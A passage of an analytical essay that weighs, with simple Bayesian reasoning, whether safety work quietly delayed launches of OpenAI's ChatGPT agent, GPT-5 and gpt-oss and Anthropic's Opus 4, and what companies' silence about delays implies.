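The lack of an announcement is evidence against a delay only to the extent that the company would have announced one. Suppose we start by assuming a 30% chance that safety work delayed a launch by several weeks. If the company would disclose 60% of such delays, finding no announcement lowers the chance to about 15%. If it would disclose only 10%, the chance falls to about 28%. These percentages are invented, and we can't estimate real ones from the known cases because nobody can count the delays that companies kept secret.

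The postponement of gpt-oss, within days of the ChatGPT agent launch, is the best evidence of how OpenAI handled delays in the summer of 2025. But Altman had publicly promised gpt-oss, and people were expecting it. OpenAI had announced no date for ChatGPT agent, so it could have delayed that launch by a week or two without explanation. The lack of an announcement is therefore only weak evidence that the agent wasn't briefly delayed.

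The lack of an announced delay is somewhat stronger evidence in GPT-5's case, because Altman had discussed its timing repeatedly and explained the change of plan in April. But he had said only that it would probably arrive that summer, so OpenAI could have delayed it by several weeks without announcing it.

The conference is better evidence of whether Opus 4 was delayed than Anthropic's silence about a delay. In 2025, Anthropic had no comparable public record of announcing safety delays. It was open about Fable 5 a year later, but by then the danger was greater and the restrictions were too obvious to hide.

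In August 2026, OpenAI compared its response to Astra with its biology preparations of June 2025. It listed stronger safeguards, more testing, outside experts and additional security controls, but no postponed launch. The omission is mild evidence that the 2025 designations hadn't caused a delay on the scale of Astra's. It doesn't rule out a delay of a few days to repair ChatGPT agent's safeguards, which OpenAI would have had little reason to mention a year later.
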